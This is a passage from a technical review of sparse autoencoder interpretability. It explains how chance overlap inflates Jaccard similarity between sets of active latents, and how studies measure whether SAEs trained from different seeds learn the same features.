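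The Gemma result suggests that the adjective removes the evidence for a latent without adding evidence against it. The analysis records the final pre-activation but not how far it fell, so the result doesn't show that the latent only just missed the threshold. With $\theta=1$, a latent that drops from 1.1 to 0.9 and one that drops from 8 to 0.2 both count as lost and near zero. The threshold explains the loss of the first, but the second has almost disappeared from the representation.

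The contrast with Mistral may also come partly from the definitions. Mistral's SAEs use a plain ReLU, so a lost latent must have a pre-activation of zero or less, and only values between $-0.1$ and 0 count as near zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, everything from $-\theta$ up to the positive threshold counts as near zero. GPT-2 Small, whose SAEs use TopK, had few lost latents in either group, as expected if many still had clearly positive pre-activations but other latents outranked them. TopK limits the number of active latents, so when the set is full, each new latent displaces another.

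Two explanations based on the SAE's dictionary seem incomplete as accounts of why adjectives remove some of a noun's latents. The first is that the directions of different latents are not perpendicular, so adding one feature can lower the pre-activation of another. Bolik and colleagues simulated this effect by adding random combinations of decoder vectors to the noun's activations. In some layers this removed as many latents as real adjectives did, but it did not reproduce the increase in lost latents with depth. The second explanation is that a specific latent, such as one for yellow tools, could replace a general one for tools. However, the Gemma SAEs, whose training is meant to discourage this, lost latents at rates broadly similar to the other SAEs.

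The size of the lost activations would help to distinguish a threshold effect from a large change in the representation. Suppose a noun activates 50 latents at strength 10 and 50 at strength 1, and adding an adjective replaces half of these 100 latents with new ones of the same strengths. Replacing either the weak half or the strong half gives a 50% rate of lost latents and a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. But the cosine similarity between the codes is 0.99 if the weak half is replaced and 0.01 if the strong half is.

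## Overlap between sets of active latents, and how much of it is chance

A Jaccard similarity of 0.33 between two sets of active latents is hard to interpret without knowing the similarity expected for unrelated inputs. As with CKA, this chance level depends on the setup. For set overlap, it depends on how many latents fire, how unevenly they fire and how much text goes into each set, and it can be below 0.001 or above 0.75. A difference in chance level between two groups can also reverse a comparison between them.

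### Chance overlap for two sets and for two latents

Suppose an SAE has $d$ latents and each of two inputs activates $k$ of them, with every set of $k$ equally likely.

1. Each latent in the first set has probability $k/d$ of belonging to the second, so the sets share $k^2/d$ latents on average.
2. The sets have $2k$ members in total, but this counts the shared ones twice. The union therefore has about $2k-k^2/d$ members.
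3. Dividing gives the chance level:

$$J_0\approx\frac{k^2/d}{2k-k^2/d}=\frac{k}{2d-k}.$$

With 100 active latents out of 16,384, two unrelated inputs share 0.6 of a latent on average, and $J_0$ is about 0.003.

Neuroscientists use the same model for groups of cells. *Spatial Memory Engram in the Mouse Retrosplenial Cortex* (2018) computes how likely a given overlap is when $a$ cells are active in one session and $b$ in the next, out of a pool of $t$. The probability that exactly $c$ cells are active in both is

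$$P(c)=\binom{a}{c}\binom{t-a}{b-c}\Big/\binom{t}{b}.$$

This allows for sets of different sizes, but it assumes that every cell in the pool is equally likely to be active and that the researcher knows which cells belong in the pool. Both assumptions often fail for SAEs.

Jaccard similarity can also compare two latents, using the sets of inputs on which each one fires. If they fire independently at rates $p$ and $q$, both fire on a share $pq$ of the inputs and at least one fires on $p+q-pq$, so

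$$J_0=\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

When both rates equal $k/d$, this reduces to the formula for sets.

Unequal firing rates also limit the maximum Jaccard similarity. If $p<q$, both latents fire on at most a share $p$ of the inputs, and at least one fires on at least a share $q$, so the similarity cannot exceed $p/q$. For latents that fire on 1% and 10% of inputs, the chance level is 0.009 and the maximum is 0.1, which they reach only if the rarer latent never fires without the other. Two latents that each fire on half the inputs have a chance level of 0.33. A score of 0.1 is therefore the maximum for the first pair but far below chance for the second. The same limit applies to two active sets of unequal size.

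### Latents that are active on almost every input

If latent $j$ fires on a share $p_j$ of inputs, two unrelated inputs both activate it with probability $p_j^2$. Adding up over all latents gives a more general chance level:

$$J_0\approx\frac{\sum_j p_j^2}{2\sum_j p_j-\sum_j p_j^2}.$$

The rates sum to L0. For a given L0, the sum of their squares is smallest when all the rates are equal, so uneven rates raise the chance level.

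Suppose that 20 of the 100 active latents are the same on every input. Two unrelated inputs then share these 20 and an average of about 0.4 others, out of a union of about 180. This raises the chance level to 0.11, nearly 40 times its earlier value. Latents that fire often, but not always, also raise the chance level. Replacing the 20 with 40 latents that each fire on half the inputs leaves L0 at 100 and gives a chance level of 0.05.

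In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) used the simple formula to judge how much random noise disrupts an SAE. Their SAEs added noise to the latents' values before selecting the top 256 of 2,048. When they passed the same token through an SAE twice, the two sets of active latents had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.109 in the main experiment and between 0.075 and 0.29 overall. The formula gives 0.067 for unrelated sets, so they concluded that the noise largely determined which latents were selected.

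The chance level could be higher than 0.067. In the ordinary TopK SAE that Baker and Li used as a baseline, 75.4% of the latents fired at less than a tenth of the average rate, so at least 237 of the 256 active latents must come from the other 504 or so. By the general formula, two unrelated tokens would share at least 111 latents, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.28. The noisy SAEs may use their latents more evenly, in which case the chance level would be closer to 0.067. Comparing the active sets of different tokens in the same noisy SAE would show how much of the 0.109 reflects the token itself.

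Bangachev and colleagues removed frequently active latents before computing the overlap. This lowers the overlap expected by chance, but the choice of cutoff can also affect the result.

### Pooling over a text or a task

Some studies collect every latent that fires anywhere in a text. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, appears somewhere in a 200-token text with probability $1-0.99^{200}\approx0.866$. If every latent fired at this rate, the chance level for two unrelated texts would be

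$$\frac{0.866}{2-0.866}\approx0.76,$$

compared with 0.005 for two single tokens. Real latents often fire in clusters, for example whenever a text is about their topic, which makes them absent from more texts than this calculation assumes.

Text length also affects the score. With the same latents, two unrelated 50-token texts would score 0.25, and a 50-token text and a 200-token text would score 0.37. A study that pools latents could therefore find that long documents resemble one another more than short ones do, even if none of them are related.

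Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested three ways of getting a set of active latents from a sentence. Only the latents active at the last token clearly separated sentences with the same meaning from unrelated ones. Taking the maximum over tokens pushed the overlap close to 1, and taking the mean gave erratic results from layer to layer. The accumulation of rare latents across tokens explains little of the overlap near 1. The SAE had about 22 active latents per token in a middle layer, and the sentences averaged 37 tokens, so if all latents fired equally often, the overlap expected by chance would be only about 0.03. Uneven firing rates or the way the pooling combined the activations must account for most of the rest.

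Pooling active latents over a whole task can make a high overlap almost unavoidable. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, Wu and Zhu (2026) studied two models that exchange vectors instead of text. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on these messages and, for each of nine tasks, collected the set of latents that fired. The average Jaccard similarity between these sets was 0.906 over the 36 pairs of tasks, with every pair between 0.878 and 0.922.

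However, only 50 of the 4,096 latents ever fired. If each task used a random 47 or 48 of them, the average overlap would be about 0.91. Two sets of 47 out of 50 must share at least 44 members, so their Jaccard similarity cannot fall below 0.88, however different the tasks are. Applying the simple formula to all 4,096 latents would instead give a chance level of 0.006, which makes the observed 0.906 look remarkable.

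Wu and Zhu warn that saturation and unequal sample sizes may inflate their figures, and they call for comparison with random sets of the same size. They also note that the small number of live latents could result from a failure in training the SAE. Their result shows that the tasks reuse the same few latents, but not that the tasks overlap more than they must with so few live latents.

### A comparison that reversed at equal sample sizes

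The clearest reversal comes from Tanveer, Mostajo-Radji and Wang (2026). *A Discrete Generative Model of Neuronal Spiking Activity on Microelectrode Arrays* analysed 18 recordings of brain organoids (brain tissue grown from stem cells) and 13 of slices of human hippocampus removed during epilepsy surgery. The model divides each recording into small patches of space and time and replaces each patch with a token from a fixed vocabulary, which has 961 tokens for patterns of activity, called motifs, and one for blank patches. This is a discrete code rather than an SAE code, but comparing which items two recordings use poses the same problem.

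| Comparison | All tokens | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Between organoid recordings | 0.394 | 0.1095 |
| Between slice recordings | 0.221 | 0.1232 |

With all the data, organoid recordings seemed to have much more in common with one another than slice recordings did. But the recordings supplied anywhere from 117 to 1,756 non-blank tokens, and a recording with more tokens has more opportunities to use each motif. The raw overlap had a correlation of 0.96 with this sample size. When Tanveer and colleagues drew the same number of tokens from every recording, the order reversed, and it stayed reversed at every sample size from 40 to 117. (Minutes of recording are a poor guide to sample size here. Fifteen of the 18 organoid recordings lasted only three minutes, which is shorter than most of the slice recordings.)

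The correction shows that the large raw difference was an effect of sample size. The evidence that slices really share more motifs is much weaker, because the remaining difference is only 0.014 and the recordings come from at most six organoids and two patients.

To interpret the overlap score under equal sampling, Tanveer and colleagues shuffled the labels that show which recording each token came from. The average overlap was then 0.1243, with a standard deviation of 0.0023, compared with 0.1087 for the real recordings. After shuffling, all recordings draw from one common pool of motifs, so this baseline represents complete sharing at this sample size, whereas the baseline in most studies represents no sharing. The real score is only slightly below 0.1243, which means that the recordings use mostly the same motifs, with small differences.

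A measure that does not use overlap leads to the same conclusion, since knowing which recording a motif came from reduces the uncertainty (entropy) about which motif it is by only 9%.

They excluded the blank token, which made up 91.7% of all tokens, arguing that it would push every overlap to about 1. That would be true if the overlap weighted tokens by how often they occur. In a plain comparison of sets, a blank token that every recording contains adds only one shared member.

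Measured overlap can also be too low when it requires exact matches. In three pairs of organoid files, the electrical signal was identical because the archive held the same recording twice. Software had identified the spikes in each copy separately. When spikes counted as shared only if they matched exactly, the best match for a typical burst of activity in the other copy had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.002 to 0.004. The underlying activity was the same, so the near-zero scores reflect how the software extracted the spikes.

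### Unrelated sentences as a baseline

The most direct way to measure chance overlap is to compare inputs known to be unrelated. Karne did this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and one converts exactly into the other, so Karne could change the script without changing the words. Karne also paired each sentence with a paraphrase and with a random unrelated sentence within three words of its length. The model was Gemma 3 27B, with SAEs of 16,384 latents.

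| What differs between the two sentences | Average Jaccard |
|---|---|
| Script only | 0.73 |
| Wording only | 0.63 |
| Language, but not script or meaning | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording, but not meaning | 0.39 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

With 22 active latents per sentence, the simple formula gives a chance level of about 0.0007. Unrelated English and Russian sentences scored 0.13, nearly 200 times that level. For sets of this size, 0.13 corresponds to about 5 shared latents out of 22, and 0.39 to about 13. Some of the 5 may be unrelated to content, because Karne took the active set at the last token. In most written sentences that token is a punctuation mark, so latents for the end of a sentence could be active in both.

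The conclusion that some latents track meaning across languages still holds under the stricter baseline. The overlap for matching sentences peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, and the general pattern held with larger dictionaries, less sparse SAEs and Llama 3.1 8B. However, the effect looks smaller when the overlap is rescaled so that 0.13 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, which lowers the average from 0.39 to 0.30.

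Absolute overlap values are not comparable between SAEs. A change of script alone gave an overlap of 0.73 for Gemma but 0.48 for Llama, whose SAEs had twice as many latents and were trained differently. Without a baseline for each, we can't conclude that Llama is more sensitive to script.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, compared the overlap they measured with uniform chance. They mapped the activations of five language models into a common space and trained one SAE there, with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. For the same text, the sets of active latents from two models had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.59 to 0.61, or about 24 shared latents out of 32. They put the similarity expected by chance at about 0.001, while the formula gives 0.0005.

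Karne's results suggest that unrelated texts could score far higher than that. An overlap of 0.6 is probably still well above such a baseline, because the models also matched closely in a separate test. When Kim and colleagues used one model's representation of a text to search another's, the same text ranked first more than 99% of the time among 3,600 candidates similar to the training data. But the common space was trained to bring matching texts together, so this result shows that the mapping works without showing that the original models already had the same features. Comparing one model's active latents for each text with the other model's for a different text would show how many of the 24 shared latents are specific to the text.

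### Shuffled labels and latents for slang

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe*, looked for latents that respond to slang in English, Hebrew and Russian. They chose words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire", and recorded which latents in Gemma 2 9B were active on them. For each language, they ranked all 131,072 latents by how much more often they were active in slang uses than in literal ones, and took the top 100. Nine latents were on all three lists in layer 9, and ten in layer 20.

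Three lists of 100 latents drawn at random from 131,072 would share $100^3/131072^2\approx0.00006$ latents on average. This baseline is much too easy to beat, because most latents never fire on these words and so could not appear in any of the lists. Kialy and colleagues used a stricter baseline. They shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language and rebuilt the lists, repeating this 10,000 times. The shuffled lists shared 0.74 latents on average and never more than 7.

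The shuffled baseline is over ten thousand times higher than the uniform one, even though shuffling makes the labels meaningless. Latents that fire often on the chosen words show larger random differences between the two groups than latents that rarely fire, so the same frequent latents can reach the top 100 in all three languages. The average of 0.74 is the overlap expected if each list were drawn at random from a common pool of about 1,160 latents instead of 131,072.

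The overlaps of 9 and 10 are above every shuffled result, which is strong evidence that the languages share some slang latents. Evidence that does not depend on overlap also supports this. When Kialy and colleagues adjusted these latents while the model was writing, its output became more or less formal in all three languages and in six others that they had not used to choose the latents. Still, most of the slang latents were specific to one language. In layer 9, 209 of the 250 distinct latents appeared on only one list.

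Shuffling the labels assumes they are interchangeable, which may not be quite true here. The Russian data cover only 15 words and the Hebrew data 18. If some words appear as slang more often than others, a latent for one of those words could rank highly without representing slang. Shuffling the labels separately for each word would control for this.

### Whether "novel" latents are only rare

The choice of baseline matters even more when low overlap is the result of interest. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) designed SAEs that need much less storage because each decoder vector has only a few non-zero entries. To see whether these SAEs learn different features from ordinary ones, Mendoza-Smith compared the sets of tokens on which latents fire, using a layer of Pythia-70M with 512 units. A latent counts as novel if its Jaccard similarity with every latent in the ordinary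 SAEs is below 0.1.

One baseline replaced each latent's firing pattern with random sets of tokens of the same size, to show how often a latent would count as novel just because it is rare. The other compared two ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds, and 68% of their latents counted as novel.

| Non-zero entries per decoder vector | Novel latents | Novel if firing were random |
|---|---|---|
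| 7 | 85% | 97% |
| 200 | 60% | nearly 100% |

The paper's main text gives the first figure as 81%, well above the random baseline, but the detailed results in the appendix put it below the baseline, meaning that the new latents match ordinary ones more often than random firing would. High novelty alone is weak evidence of new features, because almost any rare latent counts as novel. Novel latents typically fired on 0.8% to 1.0% of tokens, while those with a match above 0.5 typically fired on 2.5% or more.

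Unequal firing rates also limit Jaccard similarity. A latent that fires on 0.8% of tokens can never reach 0.1 with one that fires on more than 8%, even if the second fires every time the first does. A specific latent that forms part of a broader one would then count as novel.

The comparison between seeds is more useful for deciding whether the design changes what an SAE learns. With 7 entries per vector, the figure is 85%, well above the 68% for ordinary SAEs, so these SAEs probably do divide up the activations differently. With 50 entries it is also 68%, and with 200 it is lower, so neither shows a difference beyond the usual variation between training runs. The comparison therefore supports the original claim of novelty only for the sparsest decoders, and a different distribution of firing rates could explain part of the gap there.

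### What each correction assumes

Correcting for chance changes the order of two scores only if their chance levels or maximum scores differ. If all active sets have the same size and contain the same 20 permanent latents, those latents raise every score but don't change the ranking of the pairs. The order is most likely to change in comparisons across text lengths, layers, SAEs or groups with different amounts of data.

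Some corrections for chance adjust the coefficient itself. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (2019) gives several tests of whether two species occur together more often than they would if they were independent. A related coefficient, the centred Jaccard, subtracts the score expected under independence, so chance-level overlap scores 0. Its maximum still depends on how often the latents fire. It is 0.09 when one latent fires on 1% of inputs and the other on 10%, and 0.67 when each fires on half.

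Ecologists have also proposed replacing Jaccard similarity altogether. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, introduced an affinity index, $\alpha$, that does not depend on how common each species is. Applied to two latents A and B, it estimates

$$\alpha=\log\frac{\text{odds that B fires when A fires}}{\text{odds that B fires when A does not}}.$$

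It is 0 if the latents are independent, positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to avoid each other. Suppose we record two pairs of latents on 10,000 tokens:

| Firing rates | Tokens on which both fire | Expected by chance | Jaccard | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 50 | 10 | 0.048 | 2.2 |
| 50% and 50% | 455 | 2,500 | 0.048 | −4.6 |

The two pairs have the same Jaccard similarity, but the latents in the first pair fire together five times as often as chance predicts, and those in the second less than a fifth as often. *CooccurrenceAffinity* (Mainali and Slud, 2025) describes this problem in ecological data and provides software for computing the affinity index. When Mainali and colleagues reanalysed published data sets in 2022, affinity and Jaccard led to "profoundly different biological inferences". One of the Jaccard results had contradicted the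 theory of island biogeography, which predicts how species are distributed among islands. *Are you with me* (2025), a study of rearranged stretches of chromosome in monkeyflowers, used affinity alongside the centred Jaccard because both are zero at chance and so show whether two variants occur together more or less often than chance predicts.

Affinity suits comparisons between two latents across many inputs. When comparing two inputs, it does not correct for common latents, because it treats all latents in the dictionary as equally likely to fire. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 active latents are always on, two unrelated inputs would have an affinity of about 4.0, which looks like a very strong association. Affinity also becomes infinite when one latent never fires without the other, so analysts have to cap it.

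The other corrections leave the coefficient alone and change what it is compared with or how much data goes into it.

| Correction | What it accounts for | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of the same size | set size | every latent in the pool is equally likely to fire |
| Random firing patterns at the same rate | how rare each latent is | tokens are interchangeable, although latents often fire in clusters |
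| Unrelated inputs | uneven firing, permanent latents and pooling | the partners match the real pairs in everything except the property under study |
| Shuffled labels | uneven firing and relations between latents | the labels are interchangeable |
| Equal sampling | differences in the amount of data | the smallest sample is large enough to be informative |
| Centred Jaccard | the average score under independence | the independence model is right, and differences in the maximum do not matter |
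| Affinity | how common each latent is | inputs are interchangeable when comparing latents, or latents when comparing inputs |

When comparing two inputs to the same SAE, pairs of unrelated inputs usually make the best baseline, because they go through the same SAE and pooling as the real pairs. If the inputs in a baseline pair share a topic, the correction removes overlap due to topic as well as overlap due to chance. If they differ in length or language as well as meaning, some of the gap between the real and baseline overlap may come from those differences.

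## Whether two sparse autoencoders learned the same features

Mendoza-Smith compared SAEs trained from different seeds by the tokens on which their latents fire, and found that most latents had no counterpart. Studies more often use the cosine between decoder vectors, which requires no text. Published estimates of the share of latents that two seeds have in common range from almost none to more than 90%. Much of this range comes from differences in how researchers match latents, set the cutoff and train the SAEs.

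### How matching works

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the cosine between every decoder vector in one SAE and every decoder vector in the other.
2. Pair the latents. Nearest matching gives each latent its most similar counterpart, so several latents can have the same one. One-to-one matching uses each latent once and chooses the pairs that maximise the total cosine, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems.
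3. Count a latent as shared if the cosine with its partner reaches a cutoff.
4. Report the shared latents as a percentage of the dictionary.

The cosine cutoffs for counting two latents as shared range from 0.5 to 0.9. At a cosine of $c$, the best-fitting multiple of one latent's vector leaves a fraction $1-c^2$ of the other's squared length unexplained. That fraction is 19% at a cutoff of 0.9, 51% at 0.7 and 75% at 0.5, so two latents can count as shared even when more than half of each vector's squared length is unexplained.

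The effect of the cutoff depends on where the cosines lie. Suppose ten latents have cosines of 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.85, 0.78, 0.72, 0.45, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 with their partners. Then 30% count as shared at a cutoff of 0.9 and 60% at 0.7. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 leaves the figure at 60%, because no cosine lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

Chance is a minor problem at these cutoffs if decoder vectors are spread evenly. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, and the largest of $N$ such cosines is on average at most about $\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents on a layer with 768 units, the best chance match is therefore about

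$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 16384}{768}}\approx0.16.$$

This slightly overestimates the exact average, which is closer to 0.14. Real decoder vectors tend to point in the directions in which activations vary most, which raises the chance level. If they were spread evenly over only 50 dimensions, the best match expected by chance would be about 0.5, high enough to matter for the lowest cutoff.

### Two seeds, 42% or 30% in common

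In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. They matched latents one-to-one twice, once using the decoder vectors and once using the encoder vectors (the directions that determine when a latent fires). A latent counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On a layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them. On a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

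They then compared nine SAEs on the same Pythia layer. About 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight. So there seem to be two kinds of latent, one that recurs across training runs and one that rarely does. The latents that fired most often recurred in every SAE, and those that fired least often recurred in none. But many unmatched latents fired more often than some that recurred in every SAE.

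Some unmatched latents are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the description predicted when the latent fired. Latents found in more SAEs scored higher on average, but one latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.87 even though its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

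Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. Their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reports a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, using an architecture and settings chosen for consistency. The score is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, with no cutoff, so 0.80 does not mean that two SAEs share 80% of their latents.

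The average cosine and the percentage of shared latents can rank two pairs of SAEs differently. The ten latents in the example above have an average cosine of 0.65. Ten latents that all had a cosine of 0.69 would have a higher average, but none would count as shared at a cutoff of 0.7. An average of 0.80 means only that at least a third of the latents reach 0.7. If 42% of the latents are shared, the average could be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.83.

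The two results could therefore both describe the same pair of SAEs, but other figures from Paulo and Belrose show some real disagreement. In their Pythia pair, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest. The overall average lies between these values, so it is below 0.80. Some of the gap may arise because Paulo and Belrose also compared encoder vectors. The rest presumably comes from differences in how the two groups trained their SAEs.

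### What changes the match rate

These results from four models show how much the share can vary:

| Study | SAEs | Matching rule | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | one-to-one, encoder and decoder at 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | one-to-one, encoder and decoder at 0.7 | 30% |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | one-to-one, decoder at 0.7 | 9–11% |
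| Li | Pythia-70M, 2,048 latents | nearest, decoder at 0.9 | 31% |
| Li | Pythia-70M, 16,384 latents | nearest, decoder at 0.9 | 20% |

Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, 32 of them active at a time, and found that the share of latents two seeds had in common rose to 19.8% after 200 million activations. When Li trained SAEs of the same size on only 12,288 distinct activations, repeated more than 2,600 times, two seeds shared 0.004% of their latents, less than one latent per comparison. These SAEs had processed about 33 million activations in total, so the near-zero overlap comes mainly from the lack of distinct data rather than from too few training steps.

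The small amount of training data probably also explains part of the low overlap in the table for Llama 3.1 8B. Cho, Oh and colleagues (*FaithfulSAE*, 2025) trained those SAEs on 150 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion. Cho and colleagues used a more lenient matching rule but still found about a third as much overlap as Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B.

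The text used to train the autoencoders also affects how many latents they share. On Pythia 2.8B, Cho and colleagues found that autoencoders with two different seeds shared 29% of their latents after training on text the model had generated, but 13% after training on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. They attribute the difference to FLAN being unlike Pythia's own training text. On five other models, however, text generated by the model gave no more overlap than ordinary web text in most comparisons.

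**Dictionary size.** SAEs with larger dictionaries share a smaller percentage of their latents. In Li's SAEs, the share was 31% (about 630 latents) with dictionaries of 2,048 and 20% (about 3,200 latents) with dictionaries of 16,384, although the larger SAEs had trained on twice as many activations. Whether larger SAEs agree less or more therefore depends on whether a study reports the percentage or the number of shared latents.

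Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, only a few of which are active on any input. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAE dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. In SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents.

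SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their latents, while principal components shared at most 15%. Peng and colleagues present these results as evidence against the view that SAE features are unstable. The results are also compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, because the small dictionaries contain mostly common features, and the latents that Paulo and Belrose could not match included the rarest ones.

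**Matching rule.** Paulo and Belrose found that nearest and one-to-one matching gave nearly the same share of matched latents at a cutoff of 0.7, because most latents' one-to-one partners were also their nearest neighbours. The rule matters more when the SAEs differ in size. Between an SAE with 4,096 latents and one with 131,072, one-to-one matching can make at most 4,096 pairs. Even if every latent in the smaller SAE had a perfect match, the matched share would be 100% for the smaller SAE and 3% for the larger one.

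**Active latents and activation rule.** Increasing the number of active latents in TopK SAEs lowered the overlap between seeds. Huang and colleagues also found that it made active latents less stable under paraphrase. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty had more overlap between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity level. Earlier studies that found over 90% overlap between seeds on GPT-2 used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

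**Starting weights.** Li trained one pair of SAEs from the same starting weights but with the data in a different order. Their overlap at 0.9 fell during training but was still 30% after 200 million activations, compared with 20% for different starting weights. Although this is only one pair, it shows that matches can be left over from initialisation. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed, so matches between those SAEs may also come partly from initialisation.

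### Latents without a single counterpart

A latent with no match may still correspond to several latents in the other SAE. Li tested this by rebuilding each decoder vector as a weighted sum of the other SAE's vectors, with positive weights and at most 32 terms. The rebuilt vector had to be as close to the original as a single vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9.

| Vectors needed | Share of decoder vectors |
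|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 to 4 | 15% |
| 5 to 32 | 36% |
| not possible with 32 | 29% |

The two SAEs share a fifth of their latents if only matches between single latents count, but either dictionary can express about 70% of the other's directions as sums of 20 latents. When Li randomly rotated one dictionary, the method could not rebuild any of the vectors. This may be a weak control, because rotation also moves the dictionary away from the directions in which the layer's activations vary most. A sum of 20 latents is also hard to interpret as one feature, so these results are better evidence that the SAEs cover similar directions than that they found the same features.

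Li could rebuild 71% of the decoder vectors but only 24% of the encoder vectors, so the encoders agreed much less. Because the encoder determines when a latent fires, two SAEs may add similar directions on different inputs.

### Same direction, different activations

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that decoder similarity places no limit on activation similarity, or the reverse. They define the activation similarity of latents $j$ and $k$ as the cosine between their activations over all inputs,

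$$\rho_{jk}=\frac{\mathbb E[z_jz_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[z_j^2]\;\mathbb E[z_k^2]}},$$

where $z_j$ and $z_k$ are the activations and $\mathbb E$ is the average over inputs. The proof consists of two examples in which the latents reconstruct the model's activations perfectly.

Two latents can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Suppose the model's activation is always a positive multiple $s$ of one direction $g$, and both latents have decoder vector $g$, so their decoder vectors have a cosine of 1. One latent fires with strength $s$ when $s\le2$, and the other fires with strength $s$ when $s>2$. If $s$ takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four inputs, their activations are $(1,2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,3,4)$. Exactly one latent fires on each input, so their combined contribution is always $s\,g$, and $\rho=0$.

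**Decoder similarity can be 0 when activation similarity is 1.** Suppose the activation is $s(g_1+g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. One latent has the decoder vector $g_1$, the other has $g_2$, and both fire with strength $s$. The reconstruction is again exact. On the same four inputs, both latents have activations $(1,2,3,4)$, so $\rho=1$, but their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.

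The examples concern pairs of latents, not whole dictionaries. Two identical SAEs could both contain the two latents from the first example. Decoder matching could still pair each latent with the wrong partner, because all four cosines are 1. The measured agreement would then be perfect even though the paired latents never fire together.

In a more realistic case between these extremes, a latent in one SAE splits into several in another, each with the same decoder vector but active on only some of the inputs. If a latent splits into $\nu$ parts with equal shares of its squared activation, its activation similarity with each part is $1/\sqrt\nu$, or 0.71 for two parts and 0.58 for three. With a cutoff of 0.7 on activation similarity, each part counts as a match if there are two parts but not if there are three, although decoder similarity is 1 in both cases.

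In trained SAEs, the two kinds of similarity usually agree when the decoder match is close. Li took latents that were active on an input and had a match in the other SAE with a decoder similarity of at least 0.9. The matching latent was active on the same input 84% of the time, compared with 8% when Li shuffled the inputs. A decoder match at this cutoff is therefore good evidence that two latents respond to similar inputs, but a causal test is still needed to tell whether they affect the model's output in the same way.

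The activation similarity expected by chance also depends on how often the latents fire. If two latents fire independently at rates $p$ and $q$, each with constant strength, their expected similarity is $\sqrt{pq}$, which is 0.01 when both fire on 1% of inputs and 0.5 when both fire on half.

### Matching by transport

Suvorikova and colleagues replace pairs and cutoffs with optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. This lets one latent correspond partly to several.

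1. Give each latent in the first SAE a weight $a_j$ proportional to its average squared activation, with the weights summing to 1. Do the same for the second SAE to get $b_k$.
2. Set the cost of matching latents $j$ and $k$ to $c_{jk}=2(1-\rho_{jk})$, which is 0 for identical activations and 2 for latents that never fire together.
3. Find the table $P$ that minimises the total cost $\sum_{j,k}c_{jk}P_{jk}$, plus a penalty of adjustable strength $\varepsilon$ that spreads the matches out. The entries of $P$ cannot be negative, its rows must sum to the $a_j$ and its columns to the $b_k$.
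4. Read off $P_{jk}/a_j$, the fraction of latent $j$ assigned to latent $k$.

If one SAE has a single latent and the other splits it into two equal parts, the method assigns half of the single latent to each part. The total cost is then $2(1-0.71)\approx0.59$, well above zero even though the SAEs differ only by this split. The fractions also depend on the direction of the comparison. For one real pair of latents that respond to words such as "mom" and "dad", the method assigned 99% of the first latent to the second, but that share made up only 55% of the second.

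They first applied the method to TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. Five SAEs with 64 latents each had an average cost of 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about family. The absolute values are hard to interpret because the penalty keeps the cost above zero even when an SAE is compared with itself. The difference of 0.026 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.030, so the SAEs agreed slightly less on family stories.

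How clear this result was depended on the matching rule. Using the same activation similarities each time, they measured how many standard errors the difference was from zero:

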